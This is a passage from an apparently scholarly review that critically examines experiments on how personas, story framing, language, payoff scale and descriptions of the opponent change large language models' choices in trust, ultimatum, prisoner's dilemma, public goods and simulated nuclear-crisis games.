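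In the two older versions of the model, the selfish roles cooperated more with cooperative partners, as a strategic player would. In the newest version, from November 2023, they did not adjust significantly to the partner, so strategy is a poor explanation for their cooperation there. The altruistic roles also cooperated less with uncooperative partners in the older versions, but in the newest they cooperated at least 75% of the time with every partner.

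Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025), in *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, compared the effect of a persona with the effect of switching models. They had ChatGPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard (now Gemini) play trust games against themselves, first with no persona, then as selfish players and as unselfish players. The sender started with 12 points and could send 0, 4, 8 or 12 of them, which the experimenters tripled. The receiver also started with 12 points and could return any part of the total. They collected 600 to 700 one-shot responses for each model and persona, along with several hundred repeated games.

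Without a persona, all three models sent about half their points in the one-shot game, much as people did in an earlier laboratory experiment with 82 women. The table shows the percentage sent with each persona, using only the first round of the six-round game:

| Model | Selfish, one round | Unselfish, one round | Selfish, six rounds | Unselfish, six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | 23 | 73 | 35 | about 75 |
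| Claude | 20 | 87 | 66 | about 75 |
| Bard | about 49 | 66 | about 52 | 56 |

Changing the persona affected the amounts sent and returned 2 to 2.5 times as much as changing the model did. Changing the game had about a fifth of the persona's effect on the amounts sent, and almost no effect on the amounts returned. But these ratios depend on the personas and models compared. "Selfish" and "unselfish" are opposite instructions, whereas the three models were commercial chatbots from the same period. Milder personas or a more varied set of models would have made the persona's effect smaller relative to the model's.

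The sample is also less informative than its size suggests. The researchers typed their prompts into the public chat pages between November 2023 and January 2024, requesting 30 one-shot games or five repeated games at a time. They ran the games with personas after the games without them, so earlier answers could have influenced later ones.

Even so, the differences between the models are hard to dismiss. The selfish Bard still sent about half its points. The selfish Claude sent 20% in the one-shot game and 66% in the six-round game. Trying to build the other player's trust doesn't seem to explain the increase. The selfish Claude sent only 18% in a version where a die roll could end the game after any round, though that version still lasts about four rounds on average. In the six-round game, it also returned nothing as the receiver, so as the sender it was giving points to a player that gave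 nothing back.

### Personality traits

Psychologists often describe personality with the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in Large Language Model agents*, Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 a standard questionnaire on these traits 20 times each. All three models averaged about 4.25 out of 5 for agreeableness, compared with 3.66 for people.

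Each model then played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, including 100 games against each of five fixed opponents: always cooperate, always defect, random choice, tit-for-tat, and "grim trigger", which cooperates until the other player defects and then always defects. GPT-5 played at its minimum reasoning setting. The prompt told the model to collect as many points as possible in the long run. In the persona conditions, it also listed the five trait scores, described each in a sentence, and asked for choices that felt "natural and authentic to your personality profile".

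In one condition, the researchers told each model its own questionnaire scores. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o then cooperated more with the opponent that always defects and the one that plays at random, and earned fewer points as a result. A player who cooperates instead of defecting gets 1 point less per round against a constant defector and 1.5 points less on average against a random player. GPT-5 hardly changed its behavior against the constant defector and cooperated only a little more with the random player.

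GPT-5's play against the other three opponents changed more. Without a persona, it often cooperated until the last round and then defected, which earns 32 points against tit-for-tat, compared with 30 for cooperating throughout. Reading its own personality scores led it to cooperate with these opponents in nearly every round, giving up points despite the prompt's instruction to collect them.

The researchers then set one trait at a time to 1 or 5 and left the other four at their measured values. Agreeableness had by far the largest effect. When it was set to 1, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated with any opponent. When it was set to 5, GPT-4o cooperated so much with the two exploitative opponents that it earned less than under any other persona. GPT-5 also became more cooperative towards them, but by less. Sakai and colleagues conclude that newer models are better at protecting themselves from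 exploitation. That is plausible, but three models from one company, tested with different settings, are weak evidence for a trend.

The wording explains much of the result for agreeableness. The sentence for a score of 1 reads "You are highly competitive and skeptical, strongly prioritizing self-interest and being confrontational", which is close to an order to defect. The sentence for the highest scores tells the model to put harmony and other people's well-being first. The sentences for the other traits, such as one telling a highly neurotic agent that it worries often, don't indicate how to play.

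The other four traits may still have an effect. Whenever the researchers changed one of them, agreeableness stayed at about 4.25, so the prompt still described the model as "generally cooperative and trusting". That description could have kept cooperation high whatever the other traits were. A fairer test would change the other traits while setting agreeableness to the middle of the scale or leaving agreeableness out of the prompt.

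Yeh, Cadigan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpolative Decoding*, tried to vary the strength of a trait continuously, without writing a new prompt for each level. The model reads two prompts, one for the high end of the trait and one for the low end, and the software combines the resulting probabilities for the next word. This changes only the output, unlike methods that steer a model by altering the activations inside it. The simpler version takes a weighted average:

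combined = *λ* × high + (1 − *λ*) × low

If a word has a probability of 90% under the high prompt and 10% under the low prompt, then *λ* = 0.75 gives it 70%. In tests with personality questionnaires, this version tended to jump from one extreme to the other. The researchers therefore preferred a version that exaggerates the difference between the prompts and then rescales the result into probabilities:

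combined = high + *λ* × (high − low)

Yeh and colleagues used it in a dictator game in which the model divides $100 with a coworker. The prompts described traits from HEXACO, a personality framework similar to the Big Five that adds honesty-humility. *λ* correlated with the amount given at 0.74 for honesty-humility, 0.49 for agreeableness and −0.03 for emotionality. The three traits rank in the same order in studies of people. Yeh and colleagues do not name the model that played this game.

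Despite its name, the method was used here to test exaggerated levels of a trait, not intermediate ones. In the second formula, *λ* = 0 reproduces the high prompt and *λ* = −1 reproduces the low one, so only values between −1 and 0 give intermediate levels. The researchers used −30, −20, −10, 0, 10, 20 and 30, and every value except 0 pushes the output far beyond one of the prompts. The results show that exaggerating honesty-humility raises giving, but not whether a moderately honest persona gives a moderate amount.

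A study of the ultimatum game did include moderate personas. Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026), in *When artificial minds negotiate*, tested 17 small open models with 1 to 20 billion parameters, in more than 400,000 decisions. Their personas had five levels of the "Dark Factor", a measure of how far people pursue their own interests at others' expense. The lowest level begins "You rarely act in ways that harm others", and the highest begins "You ruthlessly pursue your own interests". Proposers could split €40 equally or keep €32 and offer €8. Responders always faced the €8 offer. The table shows the averages across models:

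| Level of selfishness | Proposers offering an equal split | Responders accepting €8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 69% |
| 2 | 77% | 78% |
| 3 | 42% | 92% |
| 4 | 18% | 86% |
| 5 | 17% | 75% |

The share of equal offers also fell among people with higher scores on the trait, but less steeply, from 90% to 34%. The paper's comparison with human responders is unreliable, because its introduction describes more selfish people as more willing to accept an unfair offer and its results describe them as less willing.

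As the personas became more selfish, the share of justifications containing "fairness" fell from 89% to 9%, and the share containing "gain" rose from 30% to 73%. Ferraz and colleagues report the same trends for both roles. They stress that the personas changed how responders justified their decisions but not what they decided, yet acceptance rose from 69% to 92% and then fell to 75%. Models also differed widely. Five accepted every offer at every persona level, while others became more or less accepting. Persona level alone accounted for 4% of the variance in responders' choices, and model-specific reactions to the persona accounted for 26%.

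The justifications are weak evidence about how the models decided. The answer format put the decision before the justification, so the justification could not have influenced the choice. The lowest level of the persona also explicitly mentions fairness and cooperation, so a model could repeat those words whatever it had chosen.

A simpler explanation for the mostly flat acceptance rates is that the personas don't clearly favour either choice. A selfish responder should accept because €8 is better than nothing. A responder who rarely harms others also has a reason to accept, because rejecting the offer costs the proposer €32. Acceptance may have fallen at the top level because that persona can enjoy other people's suffering, which gives it a reason to reject. Ferraz and colleagues suggest instead that safety training makes models resist extreme selfishness.

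A follow-up with five of the models fits the simpler explanation. The researchers rewrote the personas to spell out what each level of selfishness implied for the choice. They told the most selfish responder that taking €8 was "objectively better than taking €0", and the fairest that it felt compelled to respond to unfair treatment even at a cost. The average correlation between selfishness and acceptance rose from −0.29 to +0.46, so the models could adjust their decisions as responders when the persona spelled out which choice to favour.

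Ferraz and colleagues also ran a small check on GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, with 200 decisions per model in each role. As proposers, both models always split equally at the two lowest levels and never at the other three. The middle level describes someone who balances their own interests with those of others, but both models played it exactly like the most ruthless persona. Using such models to simulate a population would therefore produce only two kinds of people from five descriptions. As a responder, GPT-5.1 accepted every offer.

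### Occupations

Occupational personas are common in simulations of policy and business, where each agent represents an interest group. Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026), in *When Personas Override Payoffs*, studied them in a four-player game about the environment. An industrialist chooses whether to pollute, a government whether to regulate, an activist whether to campaign, and a citizen whether to buy cheap or green products. Each chooses without seeing the others' choices. The researchers call the outcome Green Transition if all four take the green action and Tragedy of the Commons if none does.

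The researchers used 53 scenarios written by GPT-5-mini. In 12 economic scenarios, such as a financial crisis, the payoffs were meant to make Tragedy the equilibrium. The researchers grouped the other 41 in their results as environmental scenarios, in which Green Transition was the payoff-optimal equilibrium. Four open models played every scenario five times, with a single model filling all four roles in each game through separate prompts. The researchers varied whether the prompt described the role's motivations and whether it stated the payoffs or left the model to infer them from the story. In every condition, they told the model to reason about Nash equilibria.

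The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in an equilibrium when the payoffs were visible:

| Model | Economic, with persona | Economic, without | Environmental, with persona | Environmental, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 0 | 99.5 | 93.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 0 | 90.2 | 50.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0 | 65.0 | 97.6 | 52.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0 | 90.0 | 74.6 | 16.6 |

Manoranjan and Gaikwad conclude that role identity overrides explicit payoffs. Results from the two Qwen models support this in the economic scenarios, where the models usually found the equilibrium without personas and never found it with them. Llama and Mistral never found it in either condition, so personas cannot explain their failure. When payoffs were hidden, no model found the equilibrium more than 7% of the time in these scenarios, with or without personas. The main result therefore comes from two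 related models and 12 scenarios.

The equilibrium rate can also be zero when some players respond to the payoffs. Tragedy requires all four players to take the self-interested action, so a single activist who always campaigns can prevent it. The detailed counts suggest that something like this happened. With personas and visible payoffs, none of the 240 economic runs ended in Tragedy or Green Transition, so the four players split every time. When the payoffs were hidden, all four of Llama's players went green in 27 of 60 economic runs, and all four of Mistral's did so in 35. Showing the payoffs therefore changed what these two models' players chose, even though they had personas.

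Removing the personas did not make Qwen2.5 32B a good strategic player either. It reached Tragedy in 90% of economic runs, but its equilibrium rate in the environmental scenarios dropped from 75% to 17%. Only 10 of its 88 equilibria across all scenarios were green. It seems to have become more inclined towards self-interested actions, whether or not the scenario favoured them.

It is also not entirely clear what counts as overriding a payoff. In game theory, a player's payoff is supposed to include everything they care about. An activist persona gives the model a reason to care about pollution that the stated payoffs may not reflect. A model that campaigns even when this lowers its stated payoff might be ignoring the payoffs, or treating them as money and adding the activist's other concerns. The experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations.

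### Personas as instructions

An obvious objection to all these studies is that a selfish persona is an instruction, so selfish play is unsurprising. Several of the prompts leave the model little room to play any other way. Phelps and Russell's prompt includes the sentence "You will make decisions that are consistent with the role outlined earlier". Ferraz and colleagues define the Dark Factor in their prompt as how far the player puts its own utility above other people's.

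Most of these results show only that models follow the personas they are given. That is enough for Phelps and Russell, who wanted to know whether a model can turn a description of a motive into suitable play, but it seriously weakens the inference from a large persona effect to unstable preferences. A few of the results do show more than models following instructions.

Models follow the same persona to very different degrees. All 17 models that Ferraz and colleagues tested made fewer equal offers as the persona became more selfish, but the correlation between selfishness and equal offers ranged from −0.04 to −0.87. With a selfish persona, Bard sent more than twice as much as Claude in the one-shot trust game, but less than Claude in the six-round game. The persona's wording and layout may explain some of this variation, as they did for GPT-5.2 in Ye and colleagues' experiment.

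A model can accept a motive and still choose the wrong action for it. Phelps and Russell's selfish roles gave away almost nothing in the dictator game, where the selfish choice is obvious, but cooperated in 41% of rounds in the prisoner's dilemma. The roles evidently followed the selfish motive, so the difficulty was more likely in working out what a selfish person would do in a repeated game. GPT-4o and GPT-5 may have made the opposite mistake, defecting too much, when Sakai and colleagues told them to prioritise self-interest. They always defected, which earns 50 points against an unconditional cooperator but only 14 against tit-for-tat, where steady cooperation earns 30. The models could not know which opponent they faced, and the textbook strategy for a game of known length is to defect throughout. But GPT-5 mostly cooperated with tit-for-tat when the prompt asked only for points, so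 the persona made it worse at serving its own interests. Qwen3 235B-A22B is a more extreme case, since it cooperated far more under a selfish persona than under a cooperative one in the payoff-scaling study.

A persona can conflict with a stated objective. When GPT-5 stopped defecting in the last round, it had instructions both to maximise its points and to act in keeping with an agreeable personality, and it gave more weight to the personality. The Qwen models in the climate game had similarly conflicting instructions. In both cases the models were still following an instruction, so these results show which instruction prevailed but are weak evidence of what the models themselves prefer. They do show that an experimenter can't assume a model will treat the stated payoffs as its goal once the prompt also gives it a character.

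Traits that imply no goal should be the best test of the objection, because they don't tell the model what to do. Results so far mostly support it. Emotionality had no effect on giving in Yeh and colleagues' dictator game, and openness, conscientiousness and neuroticism had little effect on cooperation in Sakai and colleagues' experiment. The main exception was GPT-3.5-turbo, which cooperated slightly less with the exploitative opponents when its persona was highly introverted. The large effects came from agreeableness and honesty-humility, whose descriptions include how to treat other people.

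Occupations could provide a similar test if experimenters left out the motives. Phelps and Russell include an equities trader among their competitive roles, but they describe the trader as "ruthless" and as someone who "prioritizes personal gain", so we can't tell from the result what the model associates with trading itself. A better experiment would name only the job and compare it with a persona unrelated to the game. Yeh and colleagues wrote unrelated personas as controls for their questionnaires, including one who believes that pineapple belongs on pizza, but did not use them in the dictator game.

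## Describing the same game in different words

An experimenter can also leave the player alone and retell the game. Even when the payoffs stay the same, the new words often add something:

| What changes | Example | What the new words may add |
|---|---|---|
| Story | Two governments instead of two firms | Beliefs about how governments behave, and consequences for other people |
| Relationship | Allies instead of enemies | Concern for the other player, and dealings after the game |
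| Names of the actions | "Share" and "steal" instead of A and B | A hint about which action people expect |
| Moral vocabulary | "Betray your partner" instead of "defect" | A reason to avoid the action whatever it pays |
| Language | Vietnamese instead of English | Nothing, if the translation is exact |
| Deadline | "The crisis ends on turn 12" | A last turn, after which nobody can retaliate |

In 2024 Nunzio Lorè and Babak Heydari tested whether the story or the payoffs affect models' choices more, in a study that Robinson and Burden later tried to improve on. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 play four one-shot games in five settings, and collected 300 answers for each combination. The settings were a summit of national leaders, a meeting of chief executives, a conference on environmental commitments, a talk between colleagues competing for a promotion, and a chat between friends. The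 games were the prisoner's dilemma; snowdrift, where a player does best by choosing the opposite of the other player's action; the stag hunt, where a player does best by matching it; and the prisoner's delight, where cooperating gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does.

GPT-3.5's choices depended mostly on the setting. It hardly distinguished the games and often defected even in the prisoner's delight, where defecting hurts both players. In one explanation it treated 2 points as more than 3. GPT-4 followed the payoffs, but crudely. It tended to defect when the largest payoff went to a player who exploited a cooperator, and to cooperate when the largest payoff came from mutual cooperation, so it treated the four games as two. When the game was set among friends, it leaned strongly towards cooperating in all four. Llama 2 distinguished all four games in three of the five settings,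 although the setting still shifted its choices. These models are long obsolete, and each setting had only one wording.

### Stories that leave the payoffs implicit

Robinson and Burden wanted many more stories, closer to situations a model might encounter in use. They had Llama 3.3 70B write them, each combining one of ten topics, a real or imaginary world, and two characters who were allies, enemies or neutral. They also gave Llama the prisoner's dilemma payoffs and told it not to state them in the story. Llama wrote ten stories at a time, and each new request included one-line summaries of the earlier ones so that it would not repeat itself. It wrote 100 stories for each of the 60 combinations, 6,000 in total.

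They gave the stories to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B itself, all models from 2024, at temperature zero. The prompts told the models to consider only the situation described and to ignore any future effects. The table shows how often they cooperated, in percent:

| Feature of the story | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allies | 72 | 65 | 54 |
| Neutral | 61 | 53 | 49 |
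| Enemies | 44 | about 47 | 40 |
| Global politics, 21st century | 70 | 74 | 75 |
| US business | 43 | 38 | 30 |
| Sport | 50 | 44 | 26 |
| Real world | 59 | 53 | 47 |
| Imaginary world | 59 | 57 | 48 |

The published table leaves out Claude's figure for enemies, but its other averages imply about 47%. Whether a story was set in the real world or an imaginary one made almost no difference on average, but it made a very large difference within some topics. In stories about allies in fifth-century politics, GPT-4o cooperated 98% of the time in the real world and 37% in an imaginary one. All three models made the same choice in 88% of the stories about allies in present-day global politics, but in only 43% of those about allies in the twentieth century.

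Robinson and Burden trained a classifier to predict the models' choices from each story's topic, relationship, world and option order. It was right 70–74% of the time, depending on the model, while always guessing a model's more common choice would have been right about 53–59% of the time. A second classifier, which used a numerical summary of the full text, did somewhat better, reaching 82% for Llama. Robinson and Burden conclude that the four features account for most of the predictability. The second classifier may have had an unfair advantage, since each story appeared twice with the labels swapped, and a random split could put one copy in the training data and the other in the test data.

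The story still mattered when models recognised the game. Depending on the model, between 16.5% and 70.5% of the justifications explicitly mentioned game theory or the prisoner's dilemma, and cooperation rates differed only slightly when they did. Robinson and Burden also ran a dozen other models, including smaller versions of Llama and Qwen. The topic had the largest effect on all of them except GPT-4o, which the relationship affected more. Within the Llama and Qwen families, models that scored higher on a general knowledge test tended to defect more, though this is a loose pattern across a few models.

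The study's weak point is its stories, which mostly describe outcomes in phrases like "moderate success". Some of the published examples aren't clearly prisoner's dilemmas. In one, the prime ministers of New Zealand and Sweden decide whether to endorse an American presidential candidate. The story mentions the harm to a leader who endorses alone but no gain for the one who stays neutral, so it offers no obvious temptation to defect. In another, a Roman emperor and a Persian king both get "moderate growth" whether they both build up their armies or both invest in their economies, so cooperating brings no joint gain.

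The actions also have merits of their own. A model playing the head of the International Monetary Fund chooses between strict and flexible loan conditions, and may favour one lending policy regardless of the game. In a tennis match between Rafael Nadal and Stefanos Tsitsipas, the cooperative action is apparently to play defensively. Stories like this one, in which cooperating barely makes sense, could explain the low cooperation in sport. Using a hundred stories per combination limits the effect of any one story's wording, but it doesn't correct for a difference in payoffs shared by all the stories on a topic.

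### Languages and payoff sizes

*FAIRGAME* (2025) introduced software for running the same game in many versions. A configuration file sets the payoffs, models, personas and language, and the software fills in a prompt template for that language. In its repeated prisoner's dilemmas, the models' penalties varied with the language and the pair of personas. For example, when two selfish players knew each other's persona, their penalties were tightly bunched in English and more spread out in French.

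Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, used the software to test GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large in English and Vietnamese. In one experiment, three copies of a model played a ten-round public goods game in which each could contribute 10 points or nothing. With selfish personas, contributions were at or near zero in both languages. With cooperative personas, the models generally contributed more in English. GPT-4o had the widest gap between the languages, up to 29 percentage points, and Mistral had almost none.

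Huynh and colleagues conclude that language sometimes matters as much as the choice of model. The gap for GPT-4o makes that believable for particular cases, but the study is weak evidence for anything more general. It averages only six to ten runs per condition. In the main text, Arabic and Vietnamese show the most unconditional defection, but in the appendix English does, and Vietnamese shows the most unconditional cooperation. Both passages attribute the pattern to the cultures behind the languages, so that explanation fits either result.

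*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* reports a larger test of newer models in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. The most cooperative language differed from model to model. Differences between models and in how each model responded to language accounted for most of the variation in cooperation. Language also changed how much payoff size affected cooperation. Across the ten payoff scales, cooperation varied by 8 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in Arabic and by 86 points for Grok 4.20 in English.

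So a researcher who tests a model only in English can't assume that its cooperation rate will be the same in another language. It's less clear whether the language itself causes the difference. The Arabic and Chinese prompts list the payoffs as penalties but ask the player to maximise its reward, an error inherited from the original FAIRGAME templates, so a model that followed them literally would try to maximise its penalties. The other three languages don't have this error, but each had only one template, so a difference between French and Vietnamese could come from how the templates were worded.

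Payoff size also changed the effect of personas. At the two smallest scales, where no penalty was above 1, all five models in the main analysis cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish than when it called them cooperative, with a difference of 22 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. At the larger scales, Claude cooperated 21 points more under the cooperative persona, as expected. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite showed the same reversal. An experimenter who wrote the penalties as 0.2 and 0.6 instead of 2 and 6 would have drawn the opposite conclusion about how personas affect these two models.

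Both of these later studies also tried to identify the strategies behind the choices by comparing each game with four simple rules: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, and win-stay-lose-shift. Win-stay-lose-shift cooperates after a round in which both players chose the same action and defects otherwise. Huynh and colleagues simulated games by players following these rules, some with 5% random errors, and trained a neural network to recognise the rules. The network identified the correct rule in about 94% of the games with errors. Huynh and colleagues then applied it to the models' games and kept only the labels it gave a probability above 90%.

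Such a network must pick one of the four rules even when a model follows none of them. Ten rounds also provide very little evidence, because two players who cooperate throughout fit three of the four rules. The payoff-scaling study therefore first checked which rules matched a game exactly, and used a network only to choose among several matches or to find the nearest rule when none matched. Of the games it labelled tit-for-tat, 95% matched no rule exactly, as did 97% of those it labelled win-stay-lose-shift. A report that a model "plays tit-for-tat" in Vietnamese or at high stakes usually means only that its play was closer to tit-for-tat than to the other three rules.

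### A deadline in a nuclear crisis

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in a territorial crisis. Each turn, both players announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match what they had announced. The actions ran from complete surrender to full nuclear war, and the models saw only descriptions of them. For the analysis, Payne gave each action a number, with 125 for nuclear signalling, 450 for the first use of tactical weapons and 1,000 for full nuclear war. A player won by a knockout or by being ahead at the end.

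Nine of the 21 games had no stated deadline and 12 had one. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of its eight games with a deadline, and its median peak escalation rose from 175 to 900. Claude won all six of its open-ended games but only two of six with a deadline, although its median peak stayed at about 850. GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war twice, both times because the simulation's random accidents pushed a lower choice to the top of the scale.

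The change in GPT-5.2's win rate is based on 12 games. If the deadline made no difference, a split at least this uneven would appear about 6% of the time. The change in escalation is more convincing, because GPT-5.2 never went above 450 without a deadline and always reached at least 450 with one.

It is harder to say that the deadline caused the change, because Payne built the deadlines into the scenarios and did not vary them separately, as the paper acknowledges. In the paper's summary of GPT-5.2's games, the open-ended scenarios concern alliances and shifts in power. Those with deadlines include a threat to the regime's survival and fear of a first strike, which are reasons to escalate with or without a deadline. Payne argues that the deadline is the likelier cause because each model behaved consistently across scenarios. Claude's steady peak gives this some support, since it suggests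 that the scenarios with deadlines did not push every model higher. But GPT-5.2 may have responded more to the threat. In *Shall we play a game?*, a blog post about the study, Payne (2026) quotes a justification that calls the risk "rational under existential stakes".

A deadline also changes the game itself, not just its description. A known last turn removes the threat of retaliation, as it does in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. It also leaves a player who is behind no later chance to recover, so escalating near the end can be sensible for a player who cares only about winning. A fair test of framing would use two versions of one scenario. Both would state the same final turn to both players, but only one would include language about time running out. Any difference in play would be a framing effect. Changing the final turn while keeping the language fixed would measure the effect of the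 rule. Whatever the reason for the escalation, Payne's result is a useful warning for safety testing, because a model that looked restrained in open-ended games escalated sharply in games with a deadline.

### When a different choice is sensible

A similar doubt applies to stories about friends and rival states. The payoff table lists some consequences, but a story implies others, such as future dealings, reputation or harm to people outside the game. A model that cooperates with an ally and defects against an enemy may be taking these implied consequences into account.

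With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player needs a fairly strong attachment to the other player for cooperation to be the better choice. By cooperating, a player gives up 2 points to give a cooperator 3 more, or 1 point to give a defector 4 more. A player who values an ally's points at more than two thirds of its own should therefore cooperate whatever the ally does. Moral vocabulary can have the same effect. If a player would give up more than 2 points to avoid "betraying" someone, renaming defection as betrayal makes cooperation the better choice, even though the printed payoffs haven't changed. The payoff-scaling study makes this point about moral framing in general, and cites a proposal that people have preferences about how an action is described as well as about its outcome.

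Robinson and Burden's instruction to ignore future effects rules out cooperating to keep an ally's goodwill for next time, but a player can still cooperate because it cares about the ally now. In the chat between friends, for example, Lorè and Heydari described a single meeting and told GPT-4 to maximise its own gain. GPT-4 still cooperated, explaining that because there would be no second chance, this one choice would show what the friendship was worth.

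Edits that don't plausibly change the stakes are better evidence of an unreasonable response. Robinson and Burden made one such edit by swapping the labels A and B. The swap changed the decision in 15% of stories for Claude and Llama and 21% for GPT-4o, usually towards less cooperation when the cooperative option came second. These changes are inconsistent, but the gap of 28 percentage points between GPT-4o's cooperation with allies and with enemies might be reasonable, because an ally could gain or lose from the decision.

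Rescaling the payoffs is another way to test for hidden stakes. If the story gives a model a fixed reason to cooperate, worth 5 points, cooperation should fall as the payoffs grow. In the payoff-scaling study's game, a player gives up 2 or 4 points by cooperating at the standard scale, depending on what the other player does. At the smallest scale the loss is only 0.02 or 0.04 points, so the fixed reason should outweigh it. At the largest scale the loss is 2,000 or 4,000 points, so the reason should have little effect. But cooperation rose from 44% at the smallest scale to 65% at the largest for GPT-5.4 Nano, and from 27% to 87% for Grok 4.20. A fixed reason to cooperate can't explain those increases. One explanation the researchers suggest is that models handle small decimals differently, partly because such payoffs are rare in their training text.

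In the prisoner's delight, selfishness and friendship both favour cooperating, so only spite or a failure to understand the game could explain why GPT-3.5 defected. Including such a game in every story condition would let researchers check whether a model understood the payoffs before they interpreted its choices as loyalty or hostility.

The most direct test of the relationship's effect would tell the same story about allies and about enemies, give the payoffs in numbers, and state that they already include everything the player cares about, including the other player's welfare. If the gap between allies and enemies disappeared, unlisted stakes would probably explain it. If the gap remained across many wordings, the model would be reacting to the words "ally" and "enemy" or ignoring the statement about payoffs. Adding a dictator game, as in the research on people and the Community Game,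 would help separate concern for an ally from a guess about what the ally will do.

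## What the model is told about its opponent

Researchers can change what a model is told about its opponent without changing the game. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) tested models that were told they were playing against themselves.

### Playing against its own name

In the first two of the three studies, GPT-4o always played against Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick against Qwen3 235B-A22B. Each pair played a 20-round public goods game in which each player received 10 points per round. Contributions were multiplied by 1.6 and split equally, so each player got back 0.8 points for every point either of them contributed. After every round, the models saw the total contributed and their own earnings.

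The prompt described the opponent either as "another AI agent" or by the model's own name. In both studies the name was false. The prompt told GPT-4o that it was playing GPT-4o when its opponent was Claude. The prompt also told each player to prioritise collective welfare, told it to prioritise its own payoff, or gave neither instruction. Long and Teplica ran 100 games for each of the nine combinations of these instructions under each description of the opponent.

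The table shows how many more points per round each model contributed under its own name when both players had the same instruction. A negative number means it contributed less.

| Model | Selfish, study 1 | Selfish, study 2 | Collective, study 1 | Collective, study 2 | No goal, study 1 | No goal, study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +2.98 | +0.15 | −2.25 | −0.47 | +0.51 | +0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +3.25 | +0.53 | −0.44 | −0.26 | +0.47 | +0.18 |
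| Llama 4 Maverick | +1.96 | −0.47 | −1.10 | +0.35 | +0.19 | −0.17 |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | +2.64 | −0.63 | −2.83 | −0.08 | +0.11 | −0.40 |

In the first study, all four models contributed more under their own name when both players were selfish, and less when both were supposed to serve the group. (One passage in the paper gives the opposite result for selfish pairs, but its table and conclusions support the result given here.) Every model except Llama showed a gap of 2 to 3 points in the first round, before the players had any history to react to.

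The prompts in that study repeated the rules and the opponent's identity every round and asked for the model's reasoning. Claude sometimes commented on the repetition, and in one game it counted seven reminders and wrote that they came "with increasing emphasis on the competitive framing". For the second study, Long and Teplica dropped the reminders, asked only for a number and had Gemini 2.5 Flash reword the prompts.

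Most of the effects became much smaller. GPT-4o's difference fell from 2.98 points to 0.15 with selfish instructions, and from 2.25 to 0.47 with collective ones. Over all 36 combinations of model and instructions, the average size of the difference fell from 1.8 points to 0.4. Long and Teplica describe the changes as conserved and slightly less pronounced, which overstates how well they held up. The direction of the difference matched in 22 of the 36 cases, and about 18 would match by chance.

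The wording, the reminders and the request for reasoning all changed together, so any of them could have caused the drop. The reminders repeated the name in every round, and the request for reasoning gave the model a chance to draw conclusions from it. Separating the three effects would take eight versions of the experiment, one for each combination of old and new settings.

### Other differences between the prompts

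The full prompts, printed in the appendix, differ in more than the opponent's name. In both studies, when the prompt assigned a goal, the goal came first in the unnamed version and after the opponent's name in the named version. In the first study, the named prompts with a goal also later mentioned "one other AI agent", so they contained both descriptions of the opponent.

A more serious problem is that the appendix prints the first study's selfish named prompt without the selfish instruction. The main text includes the instruction, so this may be only a copying error. But if the models received the appendix version, the study's largest effects have a simple explanation, which is that players who weren't told to be selfish contributed more than players who were. The second study's effects are small, and every selfish prompt there includes the instruction. That fits this explanation, though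 the other changes in the second study could also account for the smaller effects.

In the second study, the unnamed prompts also differ from the named ones in wording. They describe a game "against" another AI and mention "your opponent", while the named prompts describe a game "with" the named model and refer to "everyone". Engel and Rand's participants cooperated less when told they were competitors, so these words could affect a model's choices too.

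The first study's two prompts without a goal differ only in how they describe the opponent. In that comparison, the name raised contributions by 0.1 to 0.5 points out of 10. This is probably the best estimate of the name's own effect in these games, but it rests on a single wording, with no baseline for how much paraphrasing alone changes contributions.

It's also unclear whether the models recognised the name as their own. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o did not clearly recognise its own identity. GPT-4o may therefore have interpreted "You will play a game with GPT-4o" as referring to another model. Claude Sonnet 4, asked through its API, gave the right model family but not its exact name.

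### Real copies

In a third study, Long and Teplica gave four copies of the same model the same instruction and had them play together, in 50 games per condition. The pool was still multiplied by 1.6 but now split four ways, so a player got back only 0.4 points for each point it contributed.

With the collective instruction, Claude contributed up to 2.5 points more in a round under its own name, and Llama up to 1.5 more. Qwen contributed more for the first five rounds. In the first study, all three had contributed less under their own names when both players had the collective instruction. With the selfish instruction, Qwen again contributed more, by up to 2.5 points, while Llama contributed less and Claude showed no significant difference. GPT-4o showed no significant difference with any instruction.

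The model was now really playing copies of itself, as the prompt said, but it couldn't check this from the prompt, so the truth of the statement can't directly explain the reversal. Real copies do respond to one another in similar ways, which could amplify a small initial difference. The group size and the return on each point had also changed. The prompts that didn't name the other players still described playing "against" three "opponents", so some of the extra cooperation in games that used the model's own name may have come from friendlier wording.

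### When a copy is a reason to act differently

In a repeated game, a model that believes it is facing itself can have ordinary strategic reasons to change its contribution. A selfish player should contribute early if it expects its copy to return cooperation, because doing so earns more later, but should contribute nothing if it expects its copy to work out that free-riding earns more. Some models in the first study wrote that both players were AIs with similar reasoning abilities. Long and Teplica suspect that this belief explains the effect, though it could justify either contributing or free-riding.

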